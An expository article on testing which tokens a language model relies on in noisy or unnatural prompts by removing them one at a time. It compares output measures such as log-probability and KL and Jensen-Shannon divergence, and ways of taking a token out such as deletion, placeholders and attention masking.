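# Finding the tokens a language model relies on in noisy input by removing them

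## Noisy prompts, tokens and the idea of removing them

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to rewrite a sentence about an invented company, "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." The resulting string begins `(alt+eqn={\\>; {};The\\\stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc.` and continues `weekestig %}20% durch'),png encrypt render \"OK Gold-Mine.",preventDefault`. A person can pick out a few English words but would struggle to say what happened to whom. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often turn such strings back into the original sentences and answer questions about them.

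Token removal is a way to find out which parts of a noisy input a model relies on. The tester removes one piece, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. This doesn't require a theory of how the model works inside. Researchers had used the method on image classifiers and ordinary sentences for years before Duan and colleagues applied it to gibberish.

How much a model recovers from such a string depends on the task. When Duan and colleagues added an instruction to translate the text into natural language, the output matched the original word for word in 56% of cases like the GoldMine sentence, and 86% of the translations passed an automatic check of meaning. They also asked plain-English questions about 100 short contexts, which described invented people and companies so that a model could not answer from memory. Five models that had played no part in the search answered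 98% correctly from the plain sentences and 80% from the unreadable versions. On 100 easy arithmetic problems, the same models' accuracy fell from 88% to 54%. A summary by the researchers' own university, NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), gives the accuracy on these problems as 61.6%, but that figure is the share of the original accuracy that the models kept. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may score higher.

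The same five models scored 54% on the invented contexts and 27% on the arithmetic when they saw only the original words in shuffled order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. Answers were graded by keyword, and many questions required only the name of the company or person, so a model could get credit by copying the one name in the text. This explains part of the success with unreadable strings. Surviving words can't explain the rest, from 54% up to 80%, because the shuffled text also contained all the original words.

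### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or symbols. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits a rare string like "baaelkrie" into several tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so two models can split the same string in different places, and removing one token can remove different text for each model.

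Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities, for tens of thousands of tokens or more, form the next-token distribution. To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and computes a new distribution.

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. Suppose the model assigns "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of its answer, and "stock" a probability of 0.1 after "The". The two-token opening then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These products shrink quickly as sentences get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the natural logarithms are −0.693 and −2.303, and their sum, about −3.00, is the log-probability of the text. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero,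 the more likely the text.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token position by a long list of numbers called its hidden state. In the models discussed here, the hidden state at a position depends on that token and the ones before it. The model computes the next-token distribution from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. To see whether a deletion made a difference, a tester can therefore look at either the next-token probabilities or that final hidden state.

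### Kinds of noisy input

"Noisy" covers several different problems, the mildest of which is the typing error. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates four kinds of typo: a neighbouring key in place of the right one ("ideaa"), an extra letter ("greenm"), a missing letter ("Coorless") and two swapped letters ("furioulsy"). It tests 18 open models in 12 languages. Accuracy fell as typos became more frequent, and it fell most on tasks that required reasoning. At a typo rate of 70%, Qwen models' scores on mathematics problems dropped from around 40 to around 27, while their scores on judging whether one sentence follows from another dropped much less.

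Jumbling the letters inside words does surprisingly little harm. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) suggests that this is because few words become indistinguishable, and context usually resolves those that do. If one keeps the first and last letters and ignores the order of the rest, "form" and "from" become the same word, but such collisions involve only 1,372 of the roughly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus. When the language model BERT had to choose between colliding words, it chose correctly in 96.58% of some 2.5 million sentences. Those sentences were clean apart from the blank to fill, so the experiment shows that context is enough to identify the word, but not that a model relies on context this way when the whole text is scrambled. *Word Form Matters* (2025) tracked the hidden states of scrambled words across layers and found that models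 rebuild the meaning mainly from the word's form, and do so less completely as the scrambling gets heavier.

Shuffling whole words, or the parts of a fixed phrase, changes their order but leaves each piece intact. According to earlier work reviewed in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), people and models both tolerate a good deal of this. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with a single correct order. Models often explained the meaning acceptably but failed to restore the order. GPT-4o restored the order in 23% of cases when it answered directly and in 38% when it reasoned first. Answering questions about a jumbled prompt therefore does not by itself prove that a model has recovered the original sentence.

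Irrelevant text is another kind of noise, in which every sentence is readable but has nothing to do with the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a random document to the questions in eleven test sets, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8. The score was 62.5 with a random chat history and 48.0 with text made to look relevant without helping.

Text unrelated to the task can also raise a model's scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions that avoid all task vocabulary and instead describe a tone, ritual or persona. With the best of these, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with a standard request to reason step by step. The smallest model in the study, with 0.8 billion parameters, gained nothing. The search also found prompts that steered a model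 towards always choosing the first answer on offer, without instructing it to do so. A persona or protocol may affect how carefully a model answers, so these prompts are unrelated to the task in topic but not necessarily in every other way. Still, a human reader's sense of which words in a noisy prompt are irrelevant is a poor guide to which words influence the output.

The GoldMine string belongs to the last group, text that people cannot parse at all but that models respond to predictably. Unnatural strings like this one come from a search for text that models translate back into a given sentence, while machine-generated prompts come from a search for text that makes a model produce a given continuation.

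Unreadable text can also come from asking a model to compress a document without regard for human readers, as *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did. The results mix languages, emoji, arrows and abbreviations. They are much less predictable to Llama-3-8B than normal prose, and its perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability per token falls, went from 9.6 to 176.6. University students answered questions about the compressed texts less accurately than about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to its usual score. This comparison used only ten passages with three questions each, and in larger tests, how well a model read the compressed text depended on which model had written it. These texts were meant to pack meaning into every symbol, unlike the GoldMine string, which came from a search with no such aim, so one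 would expect a removal test to find few tokens in them that can be deleted without loss.

### How the search produces an unnatural string

Duan and colleagues start their search by shuffling the words of the original sentence and inserting exclamation marks at random places. The search then generates many variants of the current string, each differing from it in exactly one token, and scores each variant by the log-probability that a model would output the original sentence when asked to translate the variant. The highest-scoring variant replaces the current string, and these steps repeat until the string stops improving or the search reaches a set number of rounds.

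The search scores candidate strings with two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. It looks for the string x that maximizes the sum of log P(S | x, t) over the models, where S is the original sentence and t is the instruction to translate. Using more than one model guards against choosing a string that works only because of a quirk in one model. This seems to have worked, at least in part, since GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which had no role in the search, answered 88% and 93% of the questions about the invented contexts.

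The score depends only on whether the models can translate the string, so it doesn't reward unreadability. The string is unreadable because the search starts from disordered text and keeps swaps that improve the score, or barely lower it, even when they make no sense to a person. The score also doesn't reward using fewer tokens, so positions that contribute nothing can stay filled.

After this process, the GoldMine string still contains "stock", "last", "Inc.", "20%" and the company's name. "Price" and "week" remain, but with strange endings attached. "Increased" is gone, and the string now includes the German words "sich" and "durch" and the JavaScript command "preventDefault". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens of the original, and they report much worse results when they started without those tokens and barred the search from using them. This makes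 it less plausible that the strings are a secret code with its own vocabulary. An obvious guess is that models use the leftover words and ignore the rest.

### The removal test and its early history

We can't tell whether that guess is right just by looking at the string. Another example in Duan and colleagues starts from a word problem about a girl called Carly, who collects starfish with various numbers of arms. The unreadable version keeps the numbers 7, 5 and 14 and adds the words "algebra" and "dinner". The word "algebra" may be noise, or it may prepare the model for arithmetic.

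The removal test scores each token of a prompt, x₁ to xₙ, by how much the model's output changes without it. The tester runs the model on the whole prompt and records the output, then deletes only x₁, runs the model again and measures the distance between the two outputs. That distance is the removal score of x₁. The tester then puts x₁ back and does the same for each remaining token, which takes n + 1 runs in all. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this procedure "leave-one-out" in their survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* and describe it as the most straightforward of the methods that alter an input and observe the effect. Duan and colleagues measured the distance between hidden states at the last position, and concluded from the scores that models extract keywords from the noise.

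The idea of removing parts of the input came to language models from research on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or guessing from the background. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but the ball was visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the lettering, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. The parts of an input that activate a network's features can therefore differ from the parts its output depends on, and covering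 parts of the input tests that dependence directly.

Two groups applied the method to sentences in 2016. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) compared a network's final hidden state for "the black dog is running" with its state for the same sentence without "black", and called the difference an omission score. Their system had two branches that shared the same word representations. One was trained to predict a picture from its caption, and the other to predict the next word. Removing a noun changed the picture branch's state a lot, while removing a word like "the" barely changed it. In the word-predicting branch, the effects were spread much more evenly across words. Because the same sentence produced different scores in the two branches, a removal score describes how a model trained for a particular task responds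 to the text, rather than a property of the text itself.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied networks trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They erased one word at a time and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest, as expected. Some words received negative scores because the network did better without them. Erasure can therefore also identify words that mislead the network, which a list of helpful words would miss. One example was "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where the reviewer meant the insult kindly.

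In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 removal-based methods in a single framework. They argued that each method follows from three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to summarise each part's influence. They also traced the reasoning back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance.

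Mill's method finds causes, and a removal score can identify only a cause. If deleting "20%" from the GoldMine string changes a model's output a great deal, the tester knows that the output depends on that token. The score does not show whether the price went up or down, and the string no longer contains the word "increased", which would have helped. Similarly, a high score for "png" would show that the output depends on those three letters, but not whether they mean anything.

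## Choosing what change in the output to measure

There are several ways to compare the model's outputs before and after deleting a token, and the choice affects which tokens look important. In the formulas below, x is the full prompt, x₋ᵢ is the prompt without its i-th token, and y is the model's response to x.

### Distance between hidden states

To write the distance that Duan and colleagues measured as a formula, let h(x) be the last layer's hidden state at the last position of the full prompt. The removal score of token i is then

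‖h(x) − h(x₋ᵢ)‖₂

This is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. Duan and colleagues used only the last position, which let them treat strings of different lengths in the same way. They also ranked the tokens within each string on a scale from 0 to 1.

A tester can measure the distance between the final hidden states before and after a deletion without a reference answer, which helps when nobody knows what an unreadable prompt means. However, this distance can grow without any change in the prediction. The model first normalises the hidden state, which removes its overall length. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. If a deletion doubles every number in the state before normalisation,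 the prediction stays practically the same, but the Euclidean distance equals the original state's length. The cosine distance, which compares only directions, would be zero.

Some changes of direction also have little effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps certain directions almost to zero, and that some neurons write almost exclusively to them. These neurons lengthen the hidden state without directly affecting the logits, but normalisation then shrinks the rest of the state, which can change the model's confidence. A tester still shouldn't ignore every direction with a weak effect on the logits, because according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the weakest directions contribute more to the prediction than their size suggests.

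The effect of a change also depends on where it starts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) shows that the divergence between two next-token distributions, defined below, gives hidden states a non-Euclidean geometry. Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens. Raising the gap between their logits from 0 to 1 moves the leading token from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 5 to 6 moves it from 99.3% to 99.8%. Both steps are the same size, but the first produces a divergence about fifty times larger. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that two states close together can produce very different distributions, and that two states far apart can produce similar ones.

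This final state is normally used only to produce the next-token distribution, so a tester who can read the state can usually compare the distributions directly. A tester who still prefers to measure the distance between states can first check that distance by plotting it against the divergence between distributions, as *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) does for both Euclidean and cosine distance.

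### Probability of a fixed response

Another option is to keep the original response and compute how likely the model would be to write the same text after the shortened prompt:

sᵢ = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₋ᵢ)

*AttriBoT* (2024) uses this formula to score the parts of a document. The tester feeds in y and reads the probability of each token in y, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. A positive score means the removed token supported the response, and a negative score means the response is more likely without it. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and a fall of 0.69 nats halves the probability.

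The formula adds up the changes over all the tokens of the response. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) divide this sum by the number of tokens. Dividing doesn't change the ranking within one prompt, since every deletion is scored on the same response. It matters when comparing prompts, because an average fall of 0.1 nats per token is 1 nat in total for a ten-token response but 20 nats for a 200-token response. Averaging can also hide an important effect. If a deletion lowers the log-probability of "20" by 3 nats and doesn't change the log-probabilities of the other nine tokens in the answer, the average fall is only 0.3 nats. For arithmetic problems, it makes sense to score the tokens of the final number separately.

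This measure suits a tester who cares about one particular response. For the GoldMine string, y could be the original sentence, with the instruction to translate included in the prompt. The search that produced the string maximised the same log-probability, so the scores would show which tokens contribute to it.

The score is limited because it depends on only one response. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) points out that a model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, which may contain many other plausible continuations. Deleting a token can shift probability among those continuations without changing the probability of the one the tester chose.

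### Divergence between next-token distributions

To include the alternatives, the tester can compare the two next-token distributions in full. Let p(t) be the probability of token t after the full prompt and q(t) its probability after the deletion. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

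An invented example shows how this can disagree with the log-probability of one answer. A model has to say in one word what happened to a share price. With the full prompt, it gives "rose" a probability of 0.70, "fell" 0.20 and "stalled" 0.10. Without token A, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Without token B, they are 0.72, 0.04 and 0.24.

| Measure (invented example) | Without token A | Without token B |
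|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of "rose" | −0.69 | +0.03 |
| KL divergence from the full prompt | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Most probable answer | changes to "fell" | still "rose" |

Removing token B barely changes the log-probability of "rose". The KL divergence is still close to that for token A, because the probability of "fell" drops almost to zero and most of it moves to "stalled". An explanation of why the model answered "rose" can therefore leave out token B, but an account of how the text affects the model's predictions should include it, since B affects which other answers get substantial probability.

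*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to avoid KL divergence. First, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) differ, and the ranking of tokens can depend on which is used. If deleting token B had left "fell" at 0.02 and "stalled" at 0.26, token B would score 0.35 and token A 0.25, but with the direction reversed, token B would score 0.22 and token A 0.26. Second, KL has no upper limit. If the deletion took "fell" to exactly zero, KL(p‖q) would be infinite, even though the model would still answer "rose". With real vocabularies, a few very unlikely tokens can therefore dominate the score.

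Li, Chen and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats). If the probability of "fell" drops to zero, the divergence is only 0.092 nats. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed sentences from documents, this measure was better than the others they tried at locating the sentence that supported an answer, relative to the computation required. That is good evidence for using it with sentences in readable text, but they didn't test removing single tokens from gibberish.

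There is still a case for KL(p‖q), because it weights each change by how likely the model was to choose that token after the full prompt, which is a natural starting point for a removal test. *Context length probing* and *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) both use this direction, and *ProvenAI* defines a document's influence as the KL divergence caused by removing it. Whichever measure testers choose, they should report the direction and any small constant they add to avoid dividing by zero.

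These formulas cover only the next token. To extend them to a whole response, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) averages the KL divergence over every token of the original response. That study disables parts of the model, but the same method works for removing parts of the prompt. At each step, both runs receive the original response up to that point, so an early difference in wording can't lead to unrelated text later. If the tester adds the divergences instead of averaging them, the limit of 0.69 applies to each token and not to the total.

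### A different top prediction or a different text

A simpler test is whether the most probable next token changes. In the invented example, deleting A changes it and deleting B doesn't. A change is easy to interpret because a model that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) would then write a different token.

But a small drop in probability may be enough to change which word is most likely. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model, partway through its reasoning on a factual question, gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% as the next word. Deleting "and" from the preceding text lowered this to 8.5%, while "significant" stayed at 12.1% and became the most likely word. The drop for "complete" was substantial, at 0.53 nats, but 0.18 nats would have been enough. If "complete" had started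 at 60%, the same relative drop would have left it at about 35%, and it might still have been the most likely word.

Li, Chen and colleagues give an example in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the least likely token to the middle one leaves the top prediction unchanged, while moving 0.05 from the top token to the middle one changes it, because 0.05 is more than half the gap between them (0.045). They use this example to argue against total variation, which measures how much probability has moved in all and is 0.05 in both cases. The measure they prefer, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, does worse here because it is 0.018 for the move that leaves the prediction unchanged and 0.0013 for the move that changes it. A divergence therefore can't replace checking whether the top token changed.

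A changed prediction and a large KL divergence are more closely connected when the model is confident. Faizan and Alharthi prove that if the model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε at every step until the two texts first differ, with ε below one half, a changed greedy answer implies a KL divergence of at least 2(½ − ε)² at the step where they differ. At 90% confidence, that is at least 0.32 nats. The theorem doesn't apply at 14.4%, as in the "and" example, so it helps to report the original gap between the top two tokens along with a changed prediction. The converse doesn't hold either, since a large divergence can leave the top token in place, as with token B.

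The strictest test requires the continuation to stay identical after a deletion. The tester uses greedy decoding to generate responses of the same length from the original and shortened prompts, then compares them. This suits machine-generated prompts, since they are found by searching for a prompt that produces a specific continuation. Longer texts are more likely to fail, because a deletion can change the output at any step where the top two tokens are nearly tied. If a deletion had an independent 1% chance of changing the top token at each of 50 steps, the whole text would stay the same only about 60% of the time.

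Faizan and Alharthi measure how many tokens the answers before and after removal share, because their software didn't provide token probabilities. They acknowledge that removing text may change the model's output distribution even when the answer stays the same.

### What the sign adds

Hidden-state distances and divergences are never negative, so they measure the size of a change but not whether the deletion made the original response more or less likely. Suppose the original response is "rose", and one deletion raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.90 while another lowers it to 0.54. Both change its log-probability by about 0.25 nats, but the first deleted token had been making "rose" less likely and the second had been making it more likely.

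Jiang and colleagues score a word's effect on a whole response by the absolute change in average log-probability, reasoning that a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. This is reasonable for measuring dependence alone, but it is a poor way to identify keywords, because a junk token that makes an unnatural string harder to translate could receive the same score as the company's name. Using the absolute change would also have ranked "bonehead" among the helpful words in the film reviews that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky studied.

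Another approach keeps only the positive scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so each piece of text has a share of the support. This prevents harmful pieces from being counted as helpful, but it makes them indistinguishable from pieces that have no effect. Zhang and colleagues also select key tokens from the positive scores, but they keep the negative scores and show them in a different colour.

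A signed score can hide an effect when summed over a response. If a deletion lowers one word's log-probability by 1 nat and raises another's by 1 nat, the total is zero, and taking its absolute value doesn't help. Divergences don't cancel this way, which is a good reason to record one alongside the signed score. A positive score also doesn't measure accuracy, since a token can support a wrong answer.

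### When the model would give the same answer in other words

The likelihood of a fixed response can fall because a different wording has become more likely. In another invented example, a model starts its answer with "The" (as in "The price rose") with probability 0.80 and with "It" (as in "It rose") with probability 0.15. A deletion swaps the two probabilities. The log-probability of "The" falls by 1.67 nats, and the KL divergence is 1.09, more than four times the figure for token A above. The top prediction and the exact continuation both change, but the answer still means that the price rose.

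An experiment by Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, shows the size of this problem. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of short facts and asked it to write a biography. For a given sentence of the biography, a simple matching program picked out the facts that shared its wording. They then measured how well the sentence was preserved when the prompt contained only those facts, and when it contained only the others.

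The scores were 0.92 and 0.20 when measured by the likelihood of the original sentence, on a scale where 0 is an empty prompt and 1 is the full prompt. The gap of 0.725 suggests that the selected facts were essential. The model also wrote new biographies, and a separate program judged whether these implied the original sentence. Those scores were 0.60 and 0.54, a gap of only 0.060. Removing the matching facts made the exact wording unlikely but had little effect on whether the new text agreed with it. Paraphrase may not explain the whole difference, because the program had to choose between agreement and contradiction, so a biography that left the fact out could still have received a fairly high score.

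One remedy is to generate a new answer after each deletion and compare meanings. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the fall in log-probability together with BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are from a language model's representations of their words. A large fall in likelihood with a high BERTScore suggests that mainly the wording changed. Texts with similar representations can still make different factual claims, so for a sentence about a share price, a tester would want to check separately that the direction and the percentage are right.

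Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared log-probability with several measures of text similarity and found that the measures ranked parts of the input differently. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings also did well by the other measures. Yet when they showed explanations of news summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more of them thought the BERTScore version was more faithful. This is weak evidence against log-probability, since the participants could not see what the model had relied on and could judge only how plausible an explanation looked.

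It is often easier to avoid the problem of multiple wordings by asking a question with a short, fixed answer, such as a number or a choice between "rose" and "fell". If several wordings are still possible, the tester can add up the probabilities of those that mean the same thing and measure the change in the total.

### Matching the measure to the question

The choice also depends on what the tester can access. Measuring a change in hidden states requires a model that the tester can run, and companies that offer models over the internet may provide only the generated text.

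| Question | Measure | What the tester must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens support or oppose a particular response? | Signed change in its log-probability, per token if responses differ in length | Probabilities of a chosen text |
| Which tokens affect any of the possible next tokens? | Jensen-Shannon or KL divergence | The full next-token distribution |
| Which tokens decide what the model writes next? | Change of the top prediction, with the original gap | The top two tokens and their probabilities |
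| Does the prompt still produce a required text? | Survival of the exact continuation | Generated text |
| Does the answer still mean the same? | Comparison of newly generated answers | Generated text |
| How far does the model's internal representation move? | Distance between hidden states | Hidden states |

If the tester knows the original sentence behind an unnatural string, the best first measure is the signed log-probability of that sentence, with a divergence added to catch tokens like B. If nobody knows what the prompt means, there is no correct sentence to score, so the tester can use a divergence to find the influential tokens and then read the newly generated answers to see what changed.

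## Choosing how to take a token out

The scores in the previous section all compare a prompt with and without one token. A language model has no built-in way to process a prompt with a token missing, so the tester has to choose how to remove it. Every option changes something besides the token, and a high score can come from that side effect.

### Deleting the token

The simplest option is to delete the token and run the model on the shorter sequence. Every later token then moves one position earlier, and the tokens on either side of the deleted one become adjacent. In the GoldMine string, deleting "@" from `baaelkrie@nuier` puts `baaelkrie` directly before `nuier`.

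Deleting characters from the text can also change several tokens at once, because the tokenizer has to split the text again and may split "baaelkrienuier" in different places than it split the two original fragments. A tester who runs the model directly can avoid this by tokenizing the text first and deleting one entry from the resulting list. A tester who can only send text to a company's model can't do that, but if the tokenizer is public, they can use it to check whether the other tokens stayed the same.

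### Putting a placeholder in the gap

Replacing a token with a placeholder keeps every other token in its original position. Common placeholders are the padding token, which fills short inputs up to a standard length; the "unknown" token, which stands for words outside the vocabulary; and the mask token, which marks the words that models like BERT are trained to predict. But a placeholder is also a token, so its effect on the model's output depends on what the model learned about it in training.

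*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and describes the result as free of distortion. This is plausible for BERT, which was trained on text with masks, but doubtful for models that generate text from left to right, since most of them were never trained to treat a mask as a missing word.

A small experiment in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how badly placeholders can work in a model like GPT-2. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation method had ranked highest in a film review, removed the rest, and measured how much of GPT-2's original prediction remained. They then counted how often these tokens preserved more of the prediction than random sets of the same size. For an attention-based explanation, this happened 59.8% of the time when they deleted the other tokens, 12.9%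 when they replaced them with the unknown token, and 13.4% when they replaced them with padding. Only the removal method changed, so the placeholders alone made a fairly good explanation look much worse than chance. The test covered only 100 reviews and one old model, but it is a good reason to check padding before using it.

An ordinary word can also fill the gap. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a guide to the software library Captum, recommends a substitute that suits the context, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" in a sentence about where someone lives. The sentence stays natural, but the score reflects only the difference between the two cities. If both lead to the same continuation, the score is zero, even if the model needed some city to produce it.

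### Hiding the token inside the model

A tester with access to the model's internals can leave the text alone and block later positions from reading the token through attention, the step in which each position gathers information from itself and earlier positions. The model computes a query for each position and compares it with the keys of that position and the earlier ones. A closer match gets a larger share of attention, and the shares add up to one. The position then receives an average of the corresponding value vectors, weighted by these shares. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

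Blocking attention to a token stops the other tokens from drawing on it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method instead of deletion because it keeps the positions and doesn't require a new tokenization. The remaining tokens divide up the hidden token's share of attention. *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on discarding stored tokens, works out the effect exactly for a single layer. The other tokens' match scores don't change, but they are divided by a smaller total. If the hidden token had a 20% share, every other share grows by a quarter.

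Jiang and colleagues zero a word by setting its stored key and value vectors to zero, and they point out that its position still receives some attention. This is because a zero key gives a match score of zero, which the model turns into a weight of e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the total of all the weights.

| Share of attention (invented example) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
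| Attention to C blocked | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Key and value of C zeroed | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11, contributing nothing |

If C had started with a weight of 0.2, its share would have been only 2%. Zeroing C would raise its share to 11% and take the difference from A and B. So zeroing a token with a small share can weaken the signal from the others.

It also matters when the tester hides the token. Once the model has processed the prompt, later positions may already hold information copied from the token, and hiding it won't remove those copies. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which zeroes the vectors after the model has processed the prompt. Blocking attention to the token only when the model starts generating has the same problem. To remove the token's influence on everything after it, the tester has to block attention to it in every layer while the model processes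 the prompt. This doesn't work for the last token in the prompt, because the model computes its prediction from that token's own hidden state, but that rarely matters when a question follows the noisy string.

### Does the model react to the gap or to the loss?

The best-known objection to removal tests is that the altered prompt is unlike the text the model saw in training (out of distribution). The output may change because the gap is unusual rather than because the missing token mattered.

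Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, raised this objection for language with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, a surprisingly large drop for a comma. Their remedy was to try many substitutes and average the results:

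P(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ P(v | x₋ᵢ) · P(y | x with v in place of xᵢ)

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and BERT estimates how likely each substitute is in that position. Replacing the comma with "not" cut the positive probability to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.2% there, so that substitute had little effect on the average. Ignoring substitutes with a probability below 1 in 100,000 reduced the number to try from 30,522 to about 791 per position.

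In film reviews, words that people had labelled neutral had a mean score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring tokens one by one and tracked the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the scores are right. The area under the confidence curve was 0.497 for averaging and 0.528 for padding.

Later work weakened this evidence. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, noticed that the evaluation used BERT to replace tokens, as the averaging method did, and left out plain deletion. When they ran the evaluation by deleting tokens, plain deletion did better on film reviews, with an area of 0.424 against 0.473 for averaging. Each method did better when the evaluation took tokens out in the same way. They then used tests without this bias, such as retraining the classifier on reviews without the top-scoring words,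 and found no evidence that averaging was better. One reason was that deleting a single word barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, which left little distortion to correct.

The other reason was that averaging always gives predictable words a score close to zero. The original token is one of the possible substitutes. If its probability in that position is b, the average can't be lower than b · P(y | x), so a score based on log-probability can't exceed −log b. BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in a sentence about hot air balloons, which limits the word's score to 0.0003 nats even if the classifier relied on nothing else. Pham and colleagues found that the scores of such words stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights.

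Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five removal methods. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall to mean a less disruptive method. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy least. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and replacing token representations with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although here it had to fill many gaps at once, which is harder than filling one.

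Hase and colleagues reject the usual form of the objection. They argue that if a model's confidence drops after a replacement, the replacement caused the drop, and that this is a fact about the model. They worry instead that training never taught the model how to handle such inputs, so its reaction depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. People who read an explanation expect to learn what the model picked up from its data. Hase and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on gapped texts as well, which raised accuracy on gapped inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by 0.7 points. This doesn't help someone studying an existing chatbot, because retraining would produce a different model.

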